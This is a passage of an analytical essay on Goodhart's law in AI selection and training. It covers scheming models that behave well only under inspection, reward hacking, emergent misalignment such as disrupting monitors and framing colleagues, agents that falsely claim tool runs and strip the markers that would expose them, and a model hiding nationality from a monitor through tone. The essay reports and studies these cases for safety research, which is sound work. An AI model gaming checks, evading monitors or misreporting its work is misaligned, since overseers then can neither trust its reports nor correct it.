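A selected system may be unable to reconsider the parameters it inherited, like the rocket guidance in Manheim's 2019 series. Manheim thought this limitation was far worse for a pure controller than for one that calculates its plans. A planner that can also revise its model seems to have an advantage, but how much the revision helps depends on what the planner can observe.

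Suppose the school's app sends reminders, and each one adds 0.1 to both learning and logged time. By spring, students open the app when a reminder arrives and then walk away, so each reminder still adds 0.1 to logged time but nothing to learning. A fixed rule that sends reminders until logged time reaches a target will carry on as before. So will a planner that updates its model from the latest logs, because reminders still raise logged time by the same amount. To detect that reminders no longer improve learning, the planner would need exam results or other data that depend on learning.

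If both effects of a reminder had halved, the fixed rule would have sent twice as many reminders and reached the same level of learning. Feedback can correct for a change in how strongly an action works, but not for a change in how the measurement relates to what it is meant to track.

Search can make a wrong model more harmful. A fixed rule that never sent more than five reminders a week during selection may be limited to five afterwards, but a planner whose model predicts that each reminder adds 0.1 to learning will send 50 if that is the most it can send.

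Asking the planner to avoid side effects doesn't solve this. As Manheim pointed out in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a system estimates its side effects with the same causal model it uses to choose its action. People who approve a plan because of its predicted results rely on that model too. The school could test reminders by giving them to a random half of its students and comparing exam results. But Manheim argued that working out what causes what in a complex system requires testing causes in combination, and ten actions that might interact have 1,024 possible combinations.

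A reader of the essay suggested having the system explain how its plan would affect the proxy. If a plan to make people happier works by hacking the questionnaire that measures happiness, a person can reject it without understanding the hack. Manheim replied that this requires people to understand the domain, and that they often don't. The suggestion looks more promising for catching test tampering, which is easy to recognize once someone sees it, than for catching reminders that slowly stop working.

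Gui's experiment shows that reasoning models can also carry a habit into conditions where it no longer helps. Gui's explanation is that the models learned to look for answers in training environments that had leaked them. The test had no answers to find, but some models kept looking even after realizing that they were in a sealed-off benchmark. This doesn't prove that they couldn't reconsider. Searching the files takes little effort, so they may have judged that the small chance of success was worth it.

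Reconsidering only helps with errors like the planner's. If the contest has produced a system that aims at a high log, an accurate model of what students learn won't give it a reason to stop inflating the log.

### Goodhart or plain misspecification?

Someone could accept all this and still object to calling it causal Goodhart, on the grounds that the school simply specified the wrong objective. It wanted learning but rewarded logged time, and logged time is what it got. Demski similarly suggested in 2019 that when a controller's explicit objective differs from the purpose people built it for, the problem is arguably misspecification.

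Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the study log example, P equalled G for every student before the contest and is 3 higher than G afterwards. This is arguably not a full collapse, because the app inflates everyone's log equally and the log still ranks students correctly. If the app inflated some logs more than others, the ranking would become less accurate too. If the inflation had a variance of 1 and were independent of motivation, the correlation between P and G would fall from 1 to about 0.71.

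If the school had rewarded students for how often they opened the app, and this had never been related to learning, "misspecification" would be the better word, because there would have been no relationship to break.

The label affects where we look for the fault. The school could have found that opening the app was a bad measure by comparing it with old exam results. The same check would have found nothing wrong with logged time, because the two agreed perfectly until software began to change the log. To catch that failure, the school has to keep measuring learning after the app is in use, with exams the app can't influence.

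Whether we call the contest causal Goodhart or misspecification doesn't affect the claim that selection is immune. If we call it misspecification, it no longer counts as an example of causal Goodhart, but the school still gets an app that changes the log without teaching anyone. The planner's error would be an example either way, because even a school that really wanted learning, and asked the planner for it, would get the same inflated log.

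## Adversarial Goodhart when the selected system has its own aims

Suppose the school inspects each version of the app for a week before adopting it, to catch any that inflate the study log. It could still end up with a false log in three ways. A version with a rounding bug might be chosen because the bug adds study time to the log and the inspectors overlook it. Students might leave an app that records time correctly open while they watch films. Or the app might run on a trained model that can detect an inspection, keeps an accurate log for that week and inflates it afterwards.

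People have called all three cases "adversarial", but the rounding bug involves no agent, and the students had their own aims before the school chose an app. The model that reacts to inspections is the only case where selection could have produced the adversary. Even that model may have no aims, only a behavior that got it past the inspectors.

### A category that covers too much

Manheim and Garrabrant require a second agent, so their definition excludes the rounding bug. When the regulator creates the agent's motive, as with the bounty on cobras, they write the new motive as a sum:

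agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

For example, a student might value an evening of films at 3 and an evening of study at 1. The school then offers a prize worth 4 for each evening the log counts as study. Studying is now worth 5, but watching films with the app open is worth 7.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies language models trained against a reward model, a network that stands in for human ratings. It calls a failure adversarial when the model in training actively manipulates this proxy, which makes the selected system the adversarial agent. The models in its experiments were too weak to do this, and the paper warns that the patterns it found may not hold for models that can.

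*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's original post, argues that the adversarial category is far too broad. It is defined by who is involved, whereas the other categories are defined by statistical relationships, and it covers failures that have little in common. One example is a badly designed tax schedule. If the tax is 10% on incomes up to 50,000 and 15% on the whole of any higher income, someone who earns 50,000 keeps 45,000, but someone who earns 51,000 keeps only 43,350. Another is a program that was learning to cross a room and instead learned to walk out of bounds, because leaving ended the attempt with a reward of zero and staying usually earned less. A third is executives who inflate their company's earnings to collect bonuses.

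The respondent eventually accepted the category but still wanted to subdivide it. Manheim answered that the joint paper had already presented adversarial failure as less clear than the other categories. In later work, Manheim had concluded that every failure among several agents is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, we can't tell from the mechanism whether a failure is adversarial, and we have to ask where the conflicting goal came from.

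The school can fix the rounding bug once it finds it, and it can stop giving prizes for logged time. A model that reacts to inspections is harder to deal with, because stricter inspections may just favour models that are better at recognizing inspections.

### Digital organisms that reacted to a test

Selection can exploit a flaw in a score even when no agent is involved. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve computer programs and simulated creatures. In one, a system called GenProg was evolving a repair for a faulty sorting program. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. In another, the score measured how close a program's output came to answers stored in files. One candidate deleted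 the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score.

Deleting the files is causal Goodhart because it changes only the measurement. But random code edits produced the deletion, and the candidate had no information about why it helped.

A third account describes something closer to the app that reacts to inspections. Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors, cope with harmful mutations. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. To keep improvements in speed from complicating the study, the system paused whenever a mutation occurred, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

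Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms now performed the speed-up tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Suppose ordinary organisms double in number every hour, while these mutants multiply by 2.5 each hour. If the test deletes 50 of 100 mutants, the other 50 have about 1,950 descendants after four hours, compared with 1,600 for 100 ordinary organisms. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have outpaced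 its ancestors.

Lehman and colleagues compare the organisms' behaviour to playing dead in front of a predator. However, an organism needed only the equivalent of "if these inputs arrive, stop copying", without representing Ofria, the test or its own survival. The rule spread because the test deleted fast copiers that lacked it. The organisms that got past the second test did so without recognizing it.

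So behaviour that changes during a test is not by itself evidence of aims. In Ofria's system, the test removed fast copiers, while the normal environment favoured them. Whenever people score systems differently in tests than elsewhere, selection favours systems that behave differently in the two settings, if any candidate happens to do so.

### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a way to predict which motives training will favour. It analyses AI systems in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a system that influence what it does. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the system's actions across many situations. One could estimate this by disabling the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of the actions change. Training selects a pattern when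 it increases the pattern's influence.

The model's central claim is that patterns gain influence to the extent that the behaviour they cause gets them selected. Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a motive if it favours actions expected to bring about some result. They use motives to predict behaviour, without claiming that anything inside the system looks like a motive, and they note that any behaviour can be described this way. Finding a motive in their sense therefore does not show that a system has aims in the ordinary sense.

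Their example is a coding agent. In each training episode, its reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. In outline, the causal graph runs like this:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after release → long-term power

The arrow from reward to influence represents the training algorithm, which strengthens whatever patterns produced a well-rewarded action. To predict how much influence a motive will gain, we work out which actions it leads to and follow the arrows from those actions to influence.

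Suppose a task has ten tests worth one point each, two of which pass only wrong answers, and a reward model adds up to 5 points. An agent that only wants to write correct code passes eight tests and gets 3 points from the reward model, for a total of 11. An agent that also writes special code for the two bad tests gets 13. If it also adds flattery that raises the reward model's score to 5, it gets 15.

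A motive can also aim at something outside this chain, such as a high number in the log that records rewards. Editing the log doesn't lead training to strengthen this motive, because the training algorithm doesn't read the log. But if the agent can't edit the log, the best way to get a high number there is to earn a high reward, and then training strengthens the motive.

### Three ways to get the same score

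Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of system that could earn all 15 points.

Fitness-seekers want reward itself or something causally close to it, such as influence after release. Schemers want something that comes after release, such as long-term power, and earn reward in training because they must be selected to get what they want. The remaining possibility, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an optimal kludge, is a mixture of narrow motives that together produce the best behaviour. For example, the coding agent might like passing tests and pleasing its reader, and have a separate habit of writing special code when a test looks wrong.

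A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a mixture could behave very differently after release. The fitness-seeker would probably keep following whatever pressures resemble those in training. The schemer would try to gain power, since power is useful for almost any long-term goal. The mixture's behavior would depend on its components. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model made by Anthropic researchers that cared about reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in chat.

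Of these, the schemer is the clearest adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because it has a separate goal and uses the score to reach it. A fitness-seeker is like the student whose motive came from the prize. Many mixtures are more like the rounding bug, because each habit just fits a gap in the score.

Schemers may give up some reward to pursue their goals in other ways, such as copying their own weights to another computer, or they may mistake a trap for a real opportunity and get caught. Mixtures do badly on unfamiliar tasks for which they have no suitable habit. If the model knows what would earn reward on such a task, training will strengthen a more general motive. But if training isn't varied, and developers calculate reward in only a few ways, a few habits may be enough.

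The behaviour developers intended earns only 11 points in the example. They could raise its score by correcting the bad tests, or change the instructions to ask for the behaviour that is rewarded. Reward is only half of Mallen and Shlegeris's model, so they don't conclude that intended motives will disappear.

### Starting points and later checks

The other half is what they call the prior, meaning everything apart from rewarded behaviour that makes some patterns more likely than others. As a simplified example of how the two combine, suppose each round of training multiplies the odds between two patterns by e^(0.05d), where d is the difference in their rewards. If the intended pattern starts with odds of 100 to 1 in its favour and earns 4 points less, its odds fall to about 13.5 to 1 after ten rounds and are about even after 23. If the model never tries the behaviour that earns the extra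 reward, the difference never affects training, and the intended pattern keeps its lead.

Mallen and Shlegeris think the text a language model learned from before reinforcement learning still strongly affects its behaviour, partly because the model never tries many of the hacks that would earn reward in training. The arguments about compactness and speed in internal search also apply to motives. Compactness favours the general motives of fitness-seekers and schemers, while speed favours mixtures of narrow habits. A schemer that spends long enough doing nothing but earning reward might lose its other goal and come to want reward for its own sake.

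Developers also test a model before they release it, which adds another round of selection. Suppose that out of 100 possible models, 60 are as intended, 30 seek reward and 10 are schemers. An audit catches 27 of the reward-seekers but only 2 of the schemers. Among the models that remain, the share of intended models rises from 60% to 85%, so the audit is well worth doing. But the share of schemers rises slightly, from 10% to 11%. As in Ofria's experiment, the test removes what it can detect, so what it misses makes up a larger share of what is left.

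In May 2026, one of the two authors added that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, which might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. A system that can think about its own habits might keep some and drop others, for reasons unrelated to the rewards that produced them. Systems that share memories could also pass motives to one another, much as people acquire many of theirs from their culture. The model is therefore a better guide to what training favours than to what a reflective system would eventually want.

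### Does training on reward produce a wish for reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against expecting training to produce reward optimizers, meaning systems that reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. On Turner's account, reward in training strengthens the computations that led to it, and a system can be rewarded many times without ever wanting reward.

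Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, it computes things about rubbish and bins, so the button strengthens those computations. Later, the robot may learn what the button does. By then it is a system that tidies up, and it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would turn the robot into a system that presses buttons.

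Turner rejects the common argument that training selects the systems with the most reward and so should produce systems that want reward. The same inference fails for evolution, Turner argues, because it selected for passing on genes without producing people who care mainly about that. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If a robot gets a reward only at the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object, training equally favours wanting reward, wanting to reach the exit and wanting to reach red things.

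This partly agrees with the behavioral selection model, in which all three of those motives also earn the same score. The two differ on which motive is most likely. Turner's argument works best if the system has no thoughts about reward early in training, so that there are none to strengthen. A language model that has read about reinforcement learning may have such thoughts from the start. Turner explicitly left that case unanalysed, and also allowed that thoughts about reward might gain strength when training covers many different tasks, because they are useful in all of them. Current language models have read about reinforcement learning and are trained on many different tasks, so the argument is less reassuring about them than about the robot.

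Even where Turner's argument holds, it doesn't rule out adversaries, because a robot that cares about tidiness might want to stop anyone from changing what it cares about. Quintin Pope, who contributed to Turner's essay, says in a footnote that such a system would probably want control of the button for this reason. The argument therefore counts against one kind of fitness-seeker but much less against schemers.

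### The counting argument, premise by premise

Schemers have an argument of their own, which relies on how many of them there could be. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who wrote a long report on scheming, put the case for schemers roughly as follows:

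1. A system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal.
3. There are therefore more schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce a schemer.

The premise that non-schemers need specific goals leaves out mixtures of motives. A coding agent could earn 15 points through countless combinations of habits that include no long-term goal. Nobody has shown that schemers outnumber these combinations.

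The premise about schemers assumes that a system can work out that earning reward now will help it later. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, also question whether a system has a separate slot for a goal, which could hold paperclips or anything else. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many possible plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Searching hard for plans with a good score doesn't make it plot against the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

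Belrose and Pope mainly dispute the last step, from there being more schemers to gradient descent producing one. They use the same reasoning to reach a conclusion we know is false. Researchers trained a network on 992 examples of adding two four-digit numbers. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992, and almost all of them are wrong nearly everywhere else. If we reasoned from that count, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but it learned to add.

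Gradient descent avoids the bad solutions even though they are within reach. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on other data. Many of them had weights close to those of networks that worked well. This is good evidence that gradient descent doesn't pick at random from all the solutions that fit the training data.

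Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected counting argument, which weights each network by how likely training is to find it. A simple function usually corresponds to more parameter settings than a complicated one. If a network has 20 on-off parameters, a rule that fixes 8 of them leaves 4,096 possible networks, while a rule that fixes 18 leaves only 4. This count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. One supporter argued that it can still predict schemers, because "pursue whatever goal is stored here" is a simple rule and most goals that could be stored there would be bad. But this again assumes that the goal is stored in a separate place.

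The comparison with addition is also limited, because a network that has memorized 992 sums fails when tested on a new one, while a competent schemer answers new test questions well too. Networks' success on new data is therefore strong evidence against a random choice of functions, but weak evidence about which motive produced the good answers. Belrose and Pope's estimate of perhaps 0.1% or less for spontaneous scheming thus seems too confident. The counting argument can't justify a high estimate either until someone measures which motives training tends to find.

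### Misalignment after reward hacking

Some experiments test whether training on a flawed score has wider effects. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks from the company's real training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe that study's design and repeat it with models anyone can download.

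The Anthropic researchers first gave a model information about possible hacks, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described them. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in which the hacks worked, and ran tests unrelated to those tasks. Models that had learned to hack also behaved badly in these tests, although training on the documents alone had not caused this.

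Golechha and colleagues at AISI trained four models on programming tasks with three working hacks. The models got information about the hacks from their instructions or from about 70,000 invented documents. When the instructions described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most versions of the experiment. When the information came only from the documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models didn't. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved after training with documents, in two runs for each. The average covers six tests, three of which are in the table.

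| Model and run | Average of six tests | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

In the first run, framing a colleague accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. The smaller model also drifted towards misbehaviour when given the same training without working hacks, so the effect of hacking is clearer for the larger model. Unlike Anthropic, Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone made two of the four models behave worse. In one setting that combined documents with instructions, training made the largest model behave significantly better. They describe the misalignment as inconsistent overall.

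The two studies may also disagree about whether it helps to tell a model during training that hacking is allowed, which is meant to keep the model from learning to see itself as breaking rules. A commenter on Golechha and colleagues' post noted that a prompt asking for hacks led to the highest average rate of misbehaviour, apparently contrary to Anthropic's result, though the wide margins of error make this hard to interpret.

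Ofria's organisms survived by not copying themselves in the test. These results go further in one respect, because the coding tasks didn't reward framing a colleague. Training on a flawed score can therefore change behaviour that was never scored, which a collection of tricks for passing those particular tests wouldn't explain.

The results are weaker evidence of a single hidden aim. A model trying to escape control would have more reason to disrupt a monitor than to frame a colleague, yet the run with the most framing had a disruption rate of only 4%. The uneven rates look more like a mixture of habits, or like the model imitating a dishonest character from its training text. The documents' effect on two of the models also suggests that reading about cheating may explain part of the change.

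### When a model knows it is being tested

Recent models often recognize when they are being tested. Ofria's organisms show that this doesn't require a plan. With or without one, it makes aims harder to detect, because good behaviour in a recognizable test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe, and it couldn't find a single root cause. It has since added tests aimed at such behaviour, including a security exercise with no solution inside the permitted area. A model that breaks out of that area shows that it will pursue a task past a boundary. The agent that pressured a software maintainer in AISI's July 2026 test showed the same. But a model can have the short-term aim of finishing an exercise without having a goal that lasts beyond it.

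Mallen and Shlegeris discuss a more informative check, sometimes called an honest test. Developers offer the model a high reward for something harmful and make clear that the offer is real. For instance, they might promise the coding agent full marks for leaving a security hole in a program. A system that wants reward takes the offer, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards.

A refusal is harder to interpret. A well-behaved model refuses because the hole is harmful, and a schemer refuses because accepting would put its release at risk. To tell them apart, developers would have to convince a schemer that it could misbehave without being caught, but a model that is good at recognizing tests is unlikely to believe that.

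## Whether the method of selection makes a difference

If tests can't always reveal a model's aims, developers might prefer a selection method that doesn't favour tampering. Several alternatives to ordinary reinforcement learning seem to offer this. Some reduce reward hacking in experiments, but often for reasons other than the search method itself.

### Picking the best of n answers

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The model's weights don't change. The score depends only on the text of each answer, so nothing that happens after the user reads it can affect the choice.

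To measure how strongly this selects, we can rank all the answers the model might write from 0 (worst score) to 1 (best score). Best-of-n makes an answer at rank u more or less likely by a factor of n × u^(n−1). With n = 16, the very best answers become 16 times as likely, and answers near the middle almost never win. If we average the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers, we get the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far optimization has moved a model's output from where it started:

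KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835. For n = 60,000, it is only about 10, so each further increase in distance takes many more answers.

Even this gentle form of selection can give worse results when it chooses from too many answers. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution and the reward model scores it perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 is of average quality but gets top marks by mistake. The top-scoring answer of 16 is then, on average, 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, and the top-scoring answer of 100 is 2.27 above. But the figure falls to 1.19 for 1,000 answers and nearly to zero for 10,000, because the answer selected from that many is almost always one that was scored by mistake.

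The decline depends on how often large errors occur. In *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi study such errors mathematically without assuming any particular learning method. They construct a case in which extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and in that case optimizing the proxy too much makes the result worse.

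### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

In 2022, the OpenAI researchers behind *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Human ratings are expensive, so a large reward model took the place of people, and its score counted as the true or "gold" score. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

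best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on both the method and the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting value at d = 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing the two methods. They looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The gold score eventually declined under both methods.

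The researchers expected causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart in their data. In their example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to reward length, and optimization makes answers longer without making them better.

The length example shows a difference between the methods. Suppose an answer's length is the sum of its information and its padding, which vary independently and by equal amounts. The longest of 16 answers then has about 1.25 standard deviations more information than average, because the model wrote all 16 in its usual way. Reinforcement learning can change how the model writes, and it can keep adding padding after the model has no more information to add. Garrabrant's test is whether we find a high proxy value or cause it, so only the added padding is causal failure.

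Best-of-n loses this advantage when someone acts on the answer, for example when the greenhouse company follows the heating schedule that has the best forecast.

### Newer comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the amount of human feedback limits what optimization can achieve. In their model, the expected gain in true quality is at most:

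σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons between answers in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. If the score measures quality perfectly, the best of 16 answers gains 1.77 standard deviations, just below the formula's limit of 1.92 for K = 1.835. Once K exceeds the other term, further optimization can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information.

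Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and √log M rises by only 40% over that range. The pattern was almost identical for best-of-n and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning. But the latter only changes the probabilities of answers that the original model had already written, so it couldn't have discovered a new way to add padding. They leave experiments with actual training to future work.

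In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models. They built 72 simulated systems of rules in which a model proposes a strategy and a simulator scores the outcome. Thirty-two are based on real regulations whose loopholes were later closed, but leave out the fixes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes to fictional worlds. The researchers instructed the models to get a high score and didn't mention loopholes.

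Liu and colleagues gave four methods the same number of attempts. Best-of-n made all its attempts in one round. Repeated prompting told the model after each round which loopholes were now closed, without changing its weights. Population search used a language model to combine and mutate earlier attempts. Reinforcement learning updated the weights as loopholes closed. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

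| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Population search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, but best-of-n, which doesn't change the model's weights, did best in the fictional worlds. All four methods found many loopholes because they used a score that rewarded following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. In one airline simulation, reinforcement learning produced a plan to book cheap connecting flights and skip the last leg, taking only hand luggage because checked bags would travel on without the passenger.

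A language model judged which strategies matched known loopholes. It agreed with human judges in 93 of 100 checked cases, so small differences between the methods may not be meaningful. The rules were also simulated, so the results don't show how well any of these strategies would work in practice.

### Adding noise to the weights

Best-of-n searches among answers. Evolution strategies search among weights. The program makes N copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores them all. It then moves the original model's weights towards the noise that did well:

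new weights = old weights + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise for copy i, α is the step size, and Zᵢ is the copy's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose a model has one weight, and two copies with noise of +1 and −1 score 8 and 6. Their Z values are +1 and −1, so both terms in the sum equal 1, and the weight rises by α.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this method to train language models with billions of weights, making only 30 copies of the model at each step. They reported less reward hacking than with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers from one model and makes the above-average ones more likely.

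The evidence on hacking comes from a test of whether GRPO and evolution strategies could teach a model to give short answers. An answer scored higher the closer its length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If the task is to name a primary colour and the shortest correct answer is "Red", any three-character string gets full marks. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced nonsense symbols when the penalty for drifting from the original model was zero or very small, but larger penalties prevented this. Models trained with evolution strategies produced no such answers, even without a penalty.

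This small test used one task and one model with 7 billion weights, and its main results cover four runs per group of settings. The score also didn't measure correctness, so the hack was unusually easy to find.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, GRPO makes a random choice for every token in an answer, so it has many chances to produce a symbol that earns a high score. Evolution strategies choose the noise once for each copy, and the copy then answers without further randomness. Second, evolution strategies favour weights that still work well after small random changes, and a hack may depend on precise weights.

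The second reason applies only to fragile hacks. Suppose an honest solution scores 7 in every noisy copy. A hack that scores 10 in one copy out of ten and zero in the others averages 1, so the honest solution wins. If the same hack works in nine copies out of ten, it averages 9 and wins. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have direct evidence for their wider explanation that adding noise to the weights smooths out an irregular score.

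A later finding from the same research group complicates that explanation. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that for much of training, nearly all the noisy copies scored worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. The example with one weight shows how this can happen. Suppose changing the weight by w gives a score of 10 + w − 3w². The original scores 10, and the copies at +1 and −1 score 8 and 6. Comparing the two copies still shows which direction is better, and a small step of 0.1 in that direction raises the original's score to 10.07.

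By the end of training on Sudoku puzzles, typical copies scored several standard deviations below the original. So good solutions can also have poor neighbours, which makes it less clear that poor neighbours are what rule out hacks. Evolution strategies could still tend toward solutions whose neighbours are less bad, but the experiments didn't test this for hacks. The method also seems less like natural selection than its name suggests, since it discards every copy and uses their scores to estimate a slope.

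Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, challenged other parts of the 2025 results. They tried evolution strategies on two smaller models and four mathematics and reasoning tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. In one model they examined more closely, evolution strategies moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did, and accuracy on an unrelated test gradually fell by about 10%. They measured accuracy and forgetting, so their results neither confirm nor refute the claim about reward hacking.

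### Evolving programs and agents

Other evolutionary methods keep a population of candidates. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that stores coding agents in an archive. In each round, the system picks some as parents, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agents and archives the ones that work, so the archive preserves many lines of descent instead of only the current best agent.

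Agents sometimes claimed to have run tools that they hadn't run, and the researchers also tried to use the system to correct this. The score relied on special markers in the agents' output to detect false claims. One agent got a high score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. This is causal Goodhart, because removing the markers changed the measurement without stopping the false claims.

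Keeping a varied population did not prevent cheating here. The agent could cheat because its own code produced the markers, and it was free to edit that code. It had no access to the code that managed the archive and chose the parents, so it couldn't raise its chances of being chosen by changing that code.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that reward hacks are also a frequent problem for users of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs. In one case, the system created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. An AI reviewer that checked each experiment's set-up for known loopholes prevented some hacks, but others still appeared during the search. A language model can write a new type of list on purpose, which random edits to a program would rarely produce, so it gives the same evolutionary search more capable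 cheats to select from.

A population can also make selection depend on more than the current score. Frans and Witkowski (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, evolved candidates with two numbers, X and R. X was the candidate's score, and R determined how much its offspring could differ from it in X, so a high R helped only later generations. R rose steadily when the program let many lines of descent survive, but showed no clear trend when it kept only the best candidate in each generation.

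The search method makes a difference here, and this could be a problem. Population search favoured an effect on descendants that the score did not measure, much as population-based training favoured predictors that influenced their own future data. Some researchers now seek this effect deliberately. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how well whole lines of descent improve.

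### Rewarding one step at a time

Reinforcement learning usually strengthens an action according to all the rewards that follow it. An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later one easier to score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and each action's reward is:

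immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. Training uses no later rewards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, not on how thorough they were. The second depended on how many of the tests the code passed. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn a first reward of 1, but thorough tests lead to a second reward of 0.6 and trivial tests to a second reward of 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the test-writing step on the total, which is 1.6 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains that step on the first reward alone,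 which is 1 in both cases, so trivial tests have no advantage.

Farquhar and colleagues ran ordinary training and MONA ten times each. The models from ordinary training wrote trivial tests, and their code earned high rewards but did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The models trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

In the next experiment, a model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten version alone. In the invented data, nationality always indicated the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor's penalties stayed below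 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To check what the model was relying on, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, while the model trained with MONA was unaffected and did about as well as possible without using nationality.

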